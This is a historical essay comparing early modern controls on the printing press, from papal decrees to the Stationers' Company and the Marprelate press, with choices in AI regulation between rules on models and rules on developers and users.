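# Controlling printing and controlling AI: rules on the machine and rules on the people who use it

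## How printing worked and what a rule could attach to

Printing with movable metal type began in Mainz around 1450, and within a few decades printers were working in most of the larger towns of western Europe. A printer could use the same press and type for a prayer book, a royal ordinance or an attack on the king. From the 1470s onwards, rulers, churches and guilds made rules to limit the press to uses they approved of. Governments have faced a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2023, because a language model that drafts a business letter will also draft a fraudulent one. Both technologies raise the question of whether rules should apply to the machine or to the people who use it.

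Ali Ekber Cinar, a legal researcher, has drawn lessons for AI from English press law between the 1470s and the early 1700s. According to McGill University's *What the history of the printing press can teach us about AI* (2025), Cinar found that influence over those laws required both money and a direct connection to the technology. That finding concerns who shaped the rules. Whether anyone could enforce them depended a good deal on what they attached to.

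### Rules on things and rules on people

Artifact-level control applies to a thing, such as a press, a set of type, a text or an AI model. Actor-level control applies to a person or firm, such as a printer, bookseller or author, or the developer, deployer or user of an AI model. Limiting a town to ten presses is artifact-level control, while limiting it to ten master printers is actor-level control. The two limits have the same effect as long as every master owns one press. If a master buys a second press, it counts toward the limit on presses but not the limit on masters.

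Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, divide the options for AI along similar lines. A government can regulate models, the uses of models, or the companies that build the most powerful ones. Rules on models are artifact-level, while rules on companies are actor-level. Most rules on uses are also actor-level in practice, because the duty falls on whoever uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules that cover large developers, identified for example by their yearly research spending, partly because the technical features that distinguish a powerful model change too fast for a statute to track. Presses were easier for early modern lawmakers to define. A legal definition of "a press" could stand for more than two hundred years, because the kind of press in use in the 1560s lasted without important modification until the early nineteenth century,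 according to *The Golden Compasses*, Voet's (1969) history of the Plantin printing house in Antwerp.

The word "licence" covers two different permissions. A licence for a text was official approval of one work before anyone printed it, and the printed notice of that approval was an imprimatur. A licence for a printer was permission for a person or shop to print at all. A licensed printer could still print an unapproved pamphlet, and a shop with no right to operate could print an approved sermon. A privilege was an exclusive right from a ruler to print a work or a class of works. It protected the holder against competitors, and a text could have official approval without one.

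### The hand press, step by step

Printers assembled pages from loose metal letters. To make these, a punch-cutter carved a letter in relief on the end of a steel rod and hammered it into a small block of copper. A caster fixed the block in a mould and poured in an alloy of lead, antimony and tin, once for each copy of the letter the printer needed. According to Whiki's *Gaskell 1972*, a set of reading notes on Philip Gaskell's handbook of bibliography, printers at first employed casters themselves, and type-founding became a separate trade in the 1560s and 1570s.

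The compositor, the workman who set the text, picked letters one by one from a shallow case with a compartment for each and lined them up in a hand-held tray. He then wedged the finished pages tight in an iron frame. Printers called the locked frame of pages a forme, and each forme printed one side of a sheet. In *Moxon's Mechanick Exercises* (1683), a manual of the trade, Joseph Moxon expected the compositor to correct the author's spelling and punctuation while setting the text. So at least one workman had read a forbidden English text closely before it reached the press.

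Voet reproduces a 1567 dialogue in which one speaker explains the next stage. The men wetted the paper the day before so that it would take the ink. One pressman dabbed ink on the forme with leather-covered balls of wool. The other laid a sheet on a hinged frame, folded it down over the type and turned a handle that slid type and paper under a flat plate, the platen. He then pulled a bar to drive the platen down. The platen covered only half the forme, so he slid the forme further in and pulled again. When they had printed one side of the whole run, the two men changed the forme, turned over the heap and printed the backs.

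The sheets then hung to dry for a day to a week. A worker laid the dry heaps in order along a table and walked past them, taking one sheet from each to make up a copy. Booksellers bought most books as loose sheets and had a binder fold and sew them, while pamphlets were usually sold only stitched. Meanwhile, the pressmen scrubbed the forme with lye and the compositor put each letter back into its compartment. After that, the equipment showed little of what it had last printed.

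Two pressmen could print about 250 sheets an hour on one side. Moxon counts ten quires (240 or 250 sheets) as an hour's work for two men, and five quires for one man alone. The Frankfurt printing ordinances of 1573 had put the figure at about 240. James Moran, in a history of the press quoted in History of Information's *200-250 Sheets per Hour Remains the Standard for Hand-Press Output*, allows for tiredness over a twelve-hour day and estimates an average of around 200.

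Figures for daily output look less consistent. The Plantin-Moretus Museum, quoted in McKernan's *The printer* (2022), estimates that two men at one press printed 1,000 to 1,250 sheets a day. Apollo's *‘A good business, like a family, needs a myth’* gives 2,500 for the same firm, and a UCLA course book gives more than 3,000 for presses in general. Most of the difference disappears if the museum counts sheets printed on both sides and the others count each side separately.

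Setting type was slower and much less regular. Printers measured it in ens, units of width roughly equal to one letter, and the nominal rate was 1,000 an hour, or 12,000 in a twelve-hour day. Racket's *What the archives say about rates*, part of the documentation for printing software, draws on D. F. McKenzie's study of the Cambridge press and gives daily averages of 5,700 and 5,603 ens for two compositors there. A third, Pokins, kept up about 10,600 a day for five weeks in 1702. McKenzie thought a compositor's output depended mostly on how much he was content to earn.

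Almost anyone with modest savings could afford a press. Plantin paid 50 to 60 florins for one in the 1560s, and 50 florins was about a third of a pressman's yearly wage. An inventory made after his death in 1589 valued ten presses together at 500 florins and the cast type at 8,800, in a business worth about 18,000. The proportions varied from shop to shop. Whiki's notes put type at up to two thirds of a printer's investment and presses at 5 to 15 per cent. In Venice in 1474, a press complete with type could sell for as little as 16 ducats, according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print*.

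A printer's main expenses were paper and wages. By Voet's figures, Plantin's 1564 edition of Horace, 1,250 small copies, cost just under 55 florins in paper and wages, about the price of a press. Confiscating a press therefore cost its owner about as much as losing one modest edition. A press was also not hard to replace. Plantin had an Antwerp cabinet-maker and a locksmith build several, though the screw and platen for one of them came from Paris.

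### How long an inspector had

Pamphlets were the usual vehicle for religious and political quarrels, and according to the Glossary of Early Modern Popular Print Genres they ran to between one and twelve sheets. A sixteen-page pamphlet in quarto, the format in which a sheet folds twice to make eight pages, takes two sheets. A thousand copies take 2,000 sheets, and since each sheet has two sides, the pressmen must make 4,000 impressions. At 200 to 250 impressions an hour, one press can finish the job in 16 to 20 hours, less than two twelve-hour days.

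The typesetting takes longer. If a page holds 1,500 ens, a reasonable assumption for a small quarto, the pamphlet holds 24,000, and one compositor at the ordinary Cambridge pace needs a little over four days. The pressmen can print the first formes while the compositor sets the later ones, so the last sheet comes off the press about four and a half days after the start. Two compositors cut the total to about two and a half days. Drying then adds between a day and a week, during which the type can no longer incriminate the printer but the large stock of printed sheets can.

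If an inspector searches the shop on one random day in a month of 26 working days, the chance of catching the job in progress is roughly one in six. This assumes that the inspector knows where the shop is, and inspectors often did not. Moxon's glossary lists "hole" as the trade's word for a place where printers secretly produced unlicensed books or copied books that belonged to others. A printer who went into one needed, in Moxon's words, "Workmen Trusty and Cunning to conceal the Hole, and themselves". Having one man work the press alone meant one fewer witness, but it halved the speed, so the presswork on the pamphlet would take 32 hours or more. Two shops could also take one sheet each, which would halve the time either was exposed.

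### Where a rule could attach

A rule-maker who could not rely on catching printers in the act could regulate other steps between the type foundry and the reader. The AI counterparts in the table are rough.

| Point of control | Level | What a rule could do | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press and type founder | Artifact; actor for the founder | Limit or register presses; make founders report their customers | The model; chips and chipmakers |
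| Paper | Artifact | Tax it or track its sale | Computing time |
| Text | Artifact | Require approval before printing; ban a title | Approval of one model before release; filtering of outputs |
| Printer | Actor | License the shop; require an imprint (the printer's name and place on the item) | Developer |
| Importer | Actor | Inspect books at the port | Supplier of a foreign model |
| Bookseller | Actor | Restrict who may sell | Deployer; site that hosts models |
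| Author | Actor | Punish the writer | User who instructs the model |
| Reader | Actor | Punish possession | Person who receives the output |

Some of these points were easier to supervise than others. England bought nearly all its white paper from foreign mills, mostly French, until about 1670, so officials could in principle have watched it arrive, but blank paper would not have shown them what a printer meant to do with it. Printers were few and mostly knew one another. Whiki's notes count only 198 in London in 1668, three quarters of them journeymen (trained workers without a shop of their own). Readers were far more numerous and the hardest to supervise.

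A single law could regulate printing at several points. *Cum privilegio* (Nipps, 2014) describes an English act of 1662 that covered presses, type founders, texts, imports and booksellers. The act also relied on the Stationers' Company, the London guild that held the printing monopoly and helped to police it.

An AI model is harder to place in the table than a wooden press. It resembles a press because people use it to produce new texts, but it also resembles a book because anyone who holds the file can copy it. The resemblance to a book is clearest in an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. Confiscating a press removed it from the shop, but confiscating one copy of a model's file leaves all the other copies in place.

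### When breaking the rule pays

A simple test helps in comparing one regime with another. It is an illustration and not a formula that any court or printer used. A printer breaks the rule when

*expected profit > (chance of being caught × penalty) + extra cost of secrecy.*

In Plantin's accounts, a cheap schoolbook of 1564 cost a quarter of a stuiver a copy in paper and wages, at twenty stuivers to the florin. Suppose the forbidden pamphlet costs the same and sells at three times its cost, a common retail margin for a printer who published his own work. A thousand copies then bring in a profit of 25 florins. If secrecy costs 5 florins and the chance of capture is one in six, the job is worth the risk unless the penalty exceeds 120 florins. Losing one press, at 50 florins, is not nearly enough, but losing the right to print could be, because it takes away every later year's income as well.

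That income could be considerable for a printer in good standing. *Print and the Reformation a drama in three acts* describes how publishers came to depend on the church and the state. It explains that official notices were the best commissions because each was a single sheet, printed on one side, for one client who paid in cash. A printer who broke the rules risked losing such customers as well as being fined. Privileges gave the holder a reason to stay obedient, but they also gave everyone else a reason to print the holder's profitable titles in secret.

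Each kind of control changes a different part of the inequality. A register of presses, for instance, raises the chance of capture, and frequent searches raise the cost of secrecy. The test leaves out printers who act from belief. Moxon supposed that printers went into holes "for Lucre of Gain", but a believer who thought a book necessary for salvation might print it at a loss, and no plausible fine would deter them.

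### What the records leave out

The chance of being caught is the hardest term to estimate, because the evidence comes mainly from people who were caught. A printer who kept a secret press well hidden appears in no court record. Surviving books fill only part of the gap. Nipps notes that the standard catalogue of early English printing lists almost 1,500 items for the first year of the 1662 act, and considers this a very conservative figure because so few copies of popular titles and ephemera survive. History of Information's *The "Wide" Distribution of "Popular" Broadsides and Pamphlets by the Mid-16th Century* reports that cheap pamphlets and single sheets also circulated widely in the previous century and are rare now. These were also the items that a printer could produce fastest in secret.

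The guild's register is no better a measure. Nipps writes that far more unregistered than registered titles reached the market after 1662, but according to Whiki's notes, publishers entered about two thirds of their titles. The two accounts may cover different periods or define a title differently. A missing entry does not prove that a book was printed secretly, because a publisher might skip the register to save trouble or a fee. When a surviving copy lacks a printer's name, worn letters and damaged ornaments can sometimes identify the shop, since no two printers owned quite the same stock.

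Self-censorship leaves even less evidence. When an author burns a manuscript or a printer declines a job, there is no book to catalogue and no trial to count. This makes a regime look less effective than it was, whereas undetected printing makes it look more effective. A year with no prosecutions might mean that printers obeyed, that they hid their work successfully or that nobody was looking.

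## The first bans and approval rules, 1479 to 1559

Some of the first churchmen to regulate printing were also keen customers of the printers. In 1479 Rudolf of Scherenberg, the prince-bishop of Würzburg, brought three printers from Strasbourg to produce a breviary, the book of daily prayers for his clergy. He had already paid for a printed guide for priests to use in correcting their handwritten service books, but it had little success, and 250 copies were still in stock in 1483. Kawohl argues in *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg* that Rudolf turned to printers because he wanted uniform texts more than cheap ones. Uniformity was still a novelty in 1485, when proofreaders checked each copy of a newly printed mass book for Regensburg and thanked God that they all matched.

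Printers could reproduce a bad text as exactly as a good one. In 1470 Niccolò Perotti, a bishop and classical scholar in Rome, made the earliest known call for checks before printing. He proposed that the pope have texts examined because careless editors were spoiling the Latin classics. Within a decade the Church was using such checks against religious error.

### Who had to approve what

The University of Cologne was approving books before any pope told it to. A book of 1475 carries a note that the university had examined and licensed it, and Kawohl's *Commentary on the Imperial Privilege for Rösslin's Rose Garden* reports the same formula in twelve Cologne editions of the fifteenth century. On 18 March 1479 Pope Sixtus IV praised the university's efforts and granted it full powers of censorship, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Books*. The university itself had suggested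 the grant. *Mahnmal statt Jubiläum* adds that the grant was aimed at people who bought and read heretical books as well as those who printed them. Cologne therefore combined artifact-level control, through the approval of texts, with actor-level control over the people who printed, bought and read them.

Berthold of Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, issued a broader edict on 22 March 1485 and confirmed it in January 1486. He forbade anyone to translate a work of any kind into German, or to buy or sell a translation, until scholars from the universities of Mainz or Erfurt had approved it. Translations needed approval before they were printed or, if already in print, before they were sold. Offenders faced excommunication, confiscation and fines. Berthold argued that German lacked the words for Greek and Latin theology, and that unlearned men and women could not identify the true meaning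 of Scripture.

The edict did not cover works in Latin, which made up most of the market. Only about a fifth of the books printed in the Holy Roman Empire in the fifteenth century were in German, according to Kawohl's *Commentary on Privileges of the Imperial Senate*. Berthold also asked the Frankfurt city council to have one or two scholars examine every book offered at its fair. Booksellers brought their stock to the fair, so an inspector there did not need to know where a printer's shop was.

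In November 1487 Pope Innocent VIII issued a bull ordering bishops everywhere to approve books before they were printed. History of Information dates prepublication censorship by the Inquisition from this bull, the first papal bull on printing. It probably changed little. The Catholic Encyclopedia describes it as unheeded and names only one prelate, the archbishop of Cologne, who published it.

Alexander VI reissued the rule in 1501 for the German church provinces of Cologne, Mainz, Trier and Magdeburg. The Catholic Encyclopedia dates his bull to 1 June and Kawohl to 1 January. Archbishops or their delegates had to approve each book, free of charge, and were to look only for offences against the faith. History of Information's *Pope Alexander VI Confirms & Expands Censorship* notes that Alexander offered local authorities half of the fines. He evidently thought they needed an incentive beyond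 piety to enforce the rule.

Leo X and the bishops he had assembled in Rome set a general rule on 4 May 1515. The Fifth Lateran Council's decree *On printing books* barred anyone from printing a book or any other writing without a signed warrant. In Rome, the pope's vicar and the master of the sacred palace, the pope's official theologian, had to examine the text. Elsewhere, the bishop or an expert he appointed had to examine it together with the local inquisitor. Examiners had to sign approvals free of charge and without delay, and they risked excommunication if they did not.

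A printer who ignored the decree faced excommunication, the burning of his books, a fine of a hundred ducats towards the building of St Peter's and a year's suspension from printing. The fine would have bought six presses complete with type at the lowest known price in Venice in 1474, and the suspension may have hurt even more than the fine. The Catholic Encyclopedia calls this the first papal censorship decree that the whole Church accepted. But to enforce it, the pope needed a diligent bishop and a cooperative ruler in every town with a press.

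### Luther and the Edict of Worms

Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg in Saxony, attacked the sale of indulgences (church grants remitting punishment for sin) in his Ninety-Five Theses of 1517. Over the next three years he published 65 original works, about half of them under eight pages long. According to *Print and the Reformation*, publishers of large Latin books usually printed one big edition and shipped it across Europe. But it was easier to send a single copy of a pamphlet to the next town, where a printer could reset it and have it on sale in two days. Printers had produced 615 editions of Luther's works by April 1521.

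The Lateran rule was poorly suited to this trade. Each reprint needed approval from the local bishop and inquisitor, so one town with lax officials could supply its neighbours. In June 1520 Leo X banned everything Luther had written or would write, so officials no longer had to judge a text if they could identify him as its author.

Emperor Charles V summoned Luther to the imperial diet, the assembly of the Empire's princes and cities, at Worms in April 1521. Luther refused to withdraw his books. The edict that followed, *Edict and mandate of Charles, Fifth of this name*, dated 8 May, forbade anyone to print, buy, sell, keep or read the works of Luther or his disciples, even where they contained sound Catholic doctrine. Officials were to burn these works in public. The ban also covered writings and pictures that attacked the pope, the clergy, princes or universities. Those who disobeyed were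 guilty of treason, and their accusers would receive half the confiscated property.

The edict also contained an approval rule. In one version, which mentions Malines and the Flemish language and was probably meant for the Low Countries, the approval needed depended on the book's subject. Books that touched on Scripture needed the consent of the city clerk and the seal of a university's theology faculty. All others needed the consent of the emperor or his lieutenant. These requirements applied only to the first printing of a book.

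Wittenberg's output suggests how little the edict did where the local ruler ignored it. The town's ruler, Frederick the Wise, elector of Saxony, protected Luther. Its printers produced 123 books between 1502 and 1516, and at least 2,721 between 1517 and 1546, or about three million copies, by the count in *Print and the Reformation*. Luther wrote a third of these later titles, or roughly 900 editions. Most must have appeared after the edict, since Wittenberg had only one printing shop, and a slow one, until late 1519, and had five printers by 1525.

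GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, describes the coercion based on the edict as "more or less effective". Much depended on the prince.

### Leipzig and its neighbours

Two cousins ruled separate parts of Saxony. Frederick held Wittenberg, and Duke George, who detested Luther, held Leipzig, about 70 kilometres away. Leipzig was a much larger printing town than Wittenberg when the quarrel began. According to *Das Leipziger Druckschaffen der Jahre 1518-1539* (Claus, 1987), a catalogue of Leipzig printing, the town's printers published more editions of Luther up to 1521 than those of any other town except Wittenberg.

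George banned Luther's writings in 1520 or 1521, before the emperor did. The ban worked. Claus finds that printing of Luther's works in Leipzig practically stopped during 1521 and did not recover until the Peasants' War of 1524–25. Volkmar, in *Die Gegner der Reformation in Leipzig*, attributes much of George's success to local allies among the city's councillors, clergy, professors and merchants, who often acted before he asked. At Easter 1533, for example, the council handed out tokens at confession to identify residents who refused Catholic communion, a scheme devised by a Franciscan and a mayor.

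The ban hurt Leipzig's printers, because demand for their traditional stock had shrunk and they could not print the pamphlets that people wanted. Some of them took advantage of the nearby border. In 1522 a press opened at Grimma, in Frederick's territory, probably at the urging of the Leipzig printer Valentin Schumann. Wolfgang Stöckel, another Leipzig printer, started a branch at Eilenburg in 1523. Some of Stöckel's equipment probably went on to Allstedt in 1524 to print the works of Thomas Müntzer, a preacher far more radical than Luther and soon a leader of the peasants' revolt. If so, George's ban indirectly helped Müntzer to publish.

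It is harder to say how much of Wittenberg's growth came at Leipzig's expense. The Leipzig printer Melchior Lotter had sent his son to Wittenberg with a supply of type in 1519, before any ban, because printing Luther was profitable. Schumann tried to set up shop there in 1523 but failed. Luther's presence would have attracted printers to Wittenberg even without the ban, though the ban removed the town's strongest competitor. Soon after the ban, Leipzig printers set up shops just across the border at Grimma and Eilenburg, which is better evidence that a local rule moved production.

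The ban became less effective in 1525, when Michael Blum opened a shop in Leipzig and printed works by Luther and even revolutionary tracts. In the spring of 1527 he printed *Von der neuen Wandlung eines christlichen Lebens* ("On the new transformation of a Christian life"). Duke George had Hans Hergot, a Nuremberg printer who distributed it, beheaded in the Leipzig marketplace on 20 May. Blum escaped, and his name does not reappear on Leipzig books until 1530. The execution quieted the city's Lutheran trade, which six years of prohibition had not quite done.

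Leipzig then became a centre of Catholic publishing for a decade. The books sold poorly, so the printers worked for a fee and left the authors to bear the risk. The trade as a whole survived. Claus counts about 1,600 items from Leipzig between 1518 and 1539, or some 73 a year, and classical texts for university teaching long remained a steady part of the business. When George died in April 1539, his Lutheran brother Heinrich succeeded him and the printers had to change sides at once. George had controlled what Leipzig printed for most of 18 years, but he had not kept Lutheran ideas out of the city, where residents had petitioned for a Lutheran preacher as early as 1524.

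### Imprints, press locations and the Frankfurt fair

The emperor had no administration covering the whole Empire, so he could not copy George's methods. The imperial diets therefore handed the work to local rulers in increasingly strict terms. In 1524 the diet at Nuremberg told princes and cities to supervise their printers. In 1529 the diet at Speyer required local authorities to appoint a learned person to read every text before it was printed. A year later the diet at Augsburg made the authorities liable if they neglected this task.

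The Augsburg diet of 1530 also required every printed item to carry an imprint. The rule applied to the object, but its purpose was to identify a person. Approval required someone to read the text in advance, whereas an imprint let officials trace a pamphlet already in circulation. Officials could also spot some offences without reading the text, because a sheet without a name was illegal whatever its contents.

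A false name was much harder to spot. Claus describes a Luther edition marked "Lipsie" that probably came from Venice, and a 1521 dialogue printed in Kraków under Schumann's name. Both are older than the rule, so printers already knew the trick by 1530. Many printers left their names off, and Claus calls the unsigned German items of the period almost countless. In France and the Low Countries, printers also disguised Luther's works as ordinary devotional books and set them in common typefaces that did not identify the shop. They disguised some so well that scholars have recognised them as Luther's only fairly recently.

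In 1570 the Empire turned to a rule on the machine itself. The diet at Speyer banned presses in the countryside and allowed them only in imperial cities, university towns and towns where a prince held court, where officials could watch them more closely. The rule would have banned small border shops like the one at Eilenburg, but enforcement still depended on local rulers. An imperial ordinance of 1577 let the emperor's officials step in where those rulers did not enforce it.

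By then rulers disagreed about which books were dangerous. The electors of Saxony granted privileges for Luther's German Bible, which Catholic authorities condemned. Kawohl cites a count of 3,841 German writings that various authorities censored in the second half of the century, three quarters of them from sixteen Protestant towns. The censors largely condemned books whose printers they had no power over. A satire published in 1560, a year after the first Roman Index of forbidden books, carried a mock privilege on its last page. In it the pope forbids anyone to reprint the work in Italy, France or Spain, but admits that he can do nothing in Germany, "where the very wicked Lutherans are".

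The Frankfurt book commission, which the emperor set up towards the end of the century, avoided part of this problem. Publishers from Catholic and Protestant territories brought their books to the Frankfurt fair, so one official could inspect books from many jurisdictions. The commissioner represented the emperor and was also a canon of the city's Catholic cathedral. He could check the books that traders displayed and the privileges they claimed, but he was much less likely to find a pamphlet that a printer sold in his own town or one that a trader kept under the counter.

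### The French ban of 1535

Francis I of France went much further than any German ruler. The theology faculty in Paris had been censoring books since 1521, but the king had shielded some reformers from its harsher members. On the night of 17 October 1534, posters attacking the Catholic mass went up in Paris, Blois, Rouen, Tours and Orléans. Someone fixed one to the door of the king's bedchamber at Amboise. Antoine Marcourt, a French pastor at Neuchâtel in Switzerland, had written the posters, and Pierre de Vingle had printed them there.

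Within a day the Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's highest court, ordered a search for the culprits. The Freelance History Writer's *The French Reformation and the Day of the Placards* counts six executions by the end of November, beginning with a shoemaker's son. On 13 January 1535 a longer attack by Marcourt appeared in the streets of Paris. Francis responded by forbidding anyone in France to print anything, on pain of hanging. A history of the French Protestants at CCEL, an online library of Christian texts, calls the edict "rash and shameful" and says it was recalled.

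The suspension is usually dated to 23 February, less than six weeks later. Francis told the Parlement to name 24 suitable printers, from whom he would choose twelve to be the only ones allowed to print in Paris. They could print approved books that the public needed, but no new compositions. The king was replacing a ban on the use of presses with a licence for printers and limits on texts. The plan seems never to have taken effect, although French governments returned to limiting the number of printers in the following century.

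The ban was badly aimed, since the posters had come from Neuchâtel and closing the Paris presses would not have stopped the next batch. It also hurt the king's own side, because the Church needed service books, the courts needed printed ordinances and the university needed textbooks, all from the same shops that might print heresy. Duke George's printers could still earn a small legal income, but a printer who obeyed Francis would lose his whole income and had little reason to help find those who disobeyed. A total ban is simple to police in one respect, because any working press is proof of an offence, but enforcing this one would have meant closing down a trade on which the government relied.

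Selective bans lasted longer and achieved more. *Print and the Reformation* reports that by Luther's death in 1546, persecution in France, England and the Low Countries had driven most of his followers into exile or back into conformity. The exiles then began supplying books from abroad. From the middle of the century, pedlars carried baskets of Protestant books over the mountains from Geneva into France, and printers in Emden, in north-western Germany, worked for Dutch readers. As with Leipzig, the bans had moved much of the printing abroad, but the books now had to travel further, at greater risk to the people carrying them.

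### Henry VIII's proclamation of 1538

English Protestants also depended on foreign presses. A press at Worms printed William Tyndale's English New Testament in 1526, for example, and printers in Antwerp soon reprinted it. Henry VIII had banned 18 works in 1523, five of them by Luther. Kawohl reports that the list had grown to 85 titles three years later, but it could cover only books that officials already knew about.

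On 16 November 1538 Henry VIII issued a proclamation that applied to future books as well as existing ones. He had broken with Rome by then, but he did not want his subjects to settle doctrine for themselves. They now needed his special licence to import English books printed abroad, and anyone who imported them without it could be imprisoned and lose all their goods. Within England, nobody could print a book in English until members of the king's council, or others he appointed, had examined and licensed the text.

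Printers had been using the Latin phrase *cum privilegio regali*, "with royal privilege", in their imprints, and readers could take it for the king's approval of the contents. Henry's proclamation required them to add *ad imprimendum solum*. Historians disagree about whether this meant "for printing only" or "for the sole right to print", but on either reading the phrase referred to a right to print and not to approval of the contents. Printers also had to state the substance of the licence in plain English underneath.

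Henry's proclamation required a translated book to name its translator. If the book did not, the printer had to answer for the text as if it were his own. The licensing and import rules covered only English, much as Berthold's edict at Mainz had covered only German. Under the proclamation, a reader could still order new theology in Latin from Basel without a licence from the council.

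## The Stationers' Company and press control in England, 1557 to 1640

Henry VIII's proclamation of 1538 required printers to get approval from the king's council, but it appointed nobody to inspect their shops. On 4 May 1557 his daughter Mary I gave that work to people with a commercial interest in doing it when she granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, a London book-trade guild that dated from 1403.

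### The bargain of 1557

The charter named 97 members of the Company and allowed only members, or people with royal permission, to print anything for sale in England. In *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, Deazley (2008) notes that this restriction was unusual, because London custom generally allowed a member of one guild to practise another guild's trade. The Company's officers, a master and two wardens, could search the premises of any printer, binder or bookseller in the kingdom and seize or burn illegal books. They could also imprison offenders for up to three months without trial and fine them £5, which the Company shared with the Crown. According to *world book heritage 39a press control* (2020), only the Goldsmiths and the Pewterers had previously held a right of search.

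The preamble presented the charter as the remedy for "seditious and heretical books rhymes and treatises". Harry Ransom, a historian of copyright, accepted that explanation, but Deazley is more sceptical. The guild had already asked Henry VIII for a charter in 1542, so the idea was probably its own. In June 1558, about a year after the grant, Mary still thought it necessary to threaten owners of heretical books with martial law. When Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559, she kept its reference to defending Catholic doctrine, although she was restoring a Protestant church. A government that relied on the charter for censorship would surely have changed that reference.

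Whatever Mary intended, the charter was actor-level control. It determined who could print and who could search, but Harvey (2005), in *Law and the Regulation of Communications Technologies*, points out that it gave the Company no authority to judge the contents of a book. The Company was neither rich nor grand, ranking 56th of 63 London guilds in 1557. It was useful to the Crown mainly because nearly all legal printing now took place in London, among people who could watch one another.

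### How a book was meant to pass

The Church was mainly responsible for judging what books said. Elizabeth's Injunctions of 1559, a set of royal orders on religion, required every book to have a licence from the queen, six of her privy councillors, or two senior churchmen or university chancellors. Pamphlets, plays and ballads went to the High Commission, a church court that could fine and imprison. From 1586 the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London did most of the licensing. Two men could not read everything, so in 1588 Archbishop John Whitgift appointed a panel of twelve.

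According to Harvey, the publisher first took the manuscript to one of the bishop's chaplains, who read it, marked any cuts and signed it. The publisher then took it to Stationers' Hall, where the wardens looked for the chaplain's signature and corrections and added their own names. The Company's clerk checked the signatures again, wrote the title and the publisher's name in the register and collected sixpence. The text was supposed to go to the printer only after these steps, and the wardens could visit the shop to see what was on the press.

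The chaplain's signature licensed a text. The wardens' licence was the guild's own permission, and together with an entry in the register it gave the publisher a permanent exclusive right to the title, which other members had to respect. Authors had no such right, because they did not belong to the Company. The right gave publishers a business reason to visit Stationers' Hall, but they had much less reason to visit the chaplain. The early records fit this. Deazley cites a count by the bibliographer W. W. Greg of about 1,600 entries between 1557 and 1571, of which only about fifty record official approval. In December 1557 the wardens fined one printer four shillings for working without their licence.

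A book may have been read before printing even if the register records no approval. The early entries sit in the wardens' accounts, where a clerk had more reason to record the sixpence fee than the chaplain who approved the book. *The textual sociology of the Stationers' Registers, 1554-1605* (Waring, 2022) finds that very little is known about the Company's record-keeping procedures. Publishers may also have thought that only risky books needed approval. Of the books with recorded approval in the 1560s, 72 per cent dealt with religion or politics, and most of the rest were foreign works or translations.

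### The quarrel behind the decree of 1586

The next large change began with a dispute over schoolbooks. Elizabeth had granted patents, or royal privileges, for whole classes of books, and by 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable classes, including Bibles, law books, almanacs and the ABC. By May 1583 London had 53 presses in 23 printing houses, and six patent-holders owned 38 per cent of the presses. Printers without patents had to live on what one of them called "ballettes and toyes". The government was also uneasy about the number of presses. British History Online's *Queen Elizabeth*, a calendar of state papers, lists a June 1583 report from the bishop of London on a commission to reduce that number.

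John Wolfe, a member of the Fishmongers' Company, led the printers who held no patents. In 1582 he and a stationer named Roger Ward pirated the ABC, for which John Day held the patent. Wolfe maintained that anyone could print any lawful book, regardless of the queen's orders, and he went to prison for it. A year later he admitted his error. The Company made him a member and gave him a share in Day's patent, and he later helped it hunt for secret presses.

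Other printers continued the dispute in Star Chamber, the royal council sitting as a court, where Robert Bourne argued in February 1586 that the patents were void and asked for a trial at common law. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*, shows that the Company had been lobbying for new powers since 1584. In a petition of May 1586 it warned that heresy and treason would spread if anyone could print, and added that "if onlie knowne men doo prynte this inconvenience is avoided". The Company was arguing for actor-level control, and by "knowne men" it meant its own members.

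On 23 June the court sided with them without examining whether the patents were legal. The new decree ordered everyone with a press to report it to the Company within ten days or face a year in prison and the destruction of the press. It confined printing to London and its suburbs, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and barred new presses until the number of printers had fallen. The wardens could now seize equipment as well as books. Smiths were to melt, saw or batter the equipment until it was useless, and the Company then had to return the scrap to its owner within three months.

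Breaking the Company's own rules also became an offence that Star Chamber would punish. A printer who copied another member's schoolbook now faced the destruction of his press and six months in prison, the same penalty as for printing an unapproved attack on the bishops.

### The Marprelate press, 1588–89

The wardens soon used these powers against Robert Waldegrave, a London printer who worked for the puritans, Protestants who thought the English church was still too Catholic. In April 1588 they seized his press and type because he had printed an unauthorised attack on bishops, and the Company had the equipment destroyed. That summer Waldegrave and John Penry, a Welsh preacher, set up a secret press at the house of Elizabeth Crane, a widow, in East Molesey on the Thames.

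In October they issued the *Epistle*, the first of seven tracts under the name Martin Marprelate, which mocked the bishops in everyday language. By mid-November the queen's chief minister, Lord Burghley, was drafting a letter to Whitgift about it, and the press was being moved. History Today's *The Hunt for Martin Marprelate* describes a wagon arriving one November night at Fawsley Hall in Northamptonshire, the home of Sir Richard Knightley, a member of Parliament. The man in the wagon showed the housekeeper Knightley's ring as a token. The wagon carried two barrels of ink, a case of type, twelve reams of paper and a press in pieces. Twelve reams is just under 6,000 sheets, enough for nearly a thousand copies of a 48-page quarto.

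Waldegrave printed the second tract at Fawsley. On 29 January 1589 searchers raided the Northampton house of Penry's father-in-law and found copies of the tract, according to *The Marprelate Tracts*, a local study. Around the same time the press moved to Coventry, to a house belonging to John Hales, where Waldegrave printed two more. He then left, and John Hodgkins took over with two assistants, Valentine Simms and Arthur Thomlyn, working at Wolston Priory in Warwickshire, Roger Wigston's home. The Rise of the Protestants' *Martin Marprelate. Part 2, Progression* dates the fifth tract, printed there, to 22 July, and the sixth followed within days.

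Hodgkins and his men then went north. According to the usual account, they gave themselves away at Warrington, where some type spilled from their cart and Hodgkins told the bystanders that it was shot. On 14 August agents of the Earl of Derby caught all three men in a rented house at Newton, near Manchester. The Rise of the Protestants reports that they had just begun another tract. A seventh tract came out that autumn, so the searchers had not found everything.

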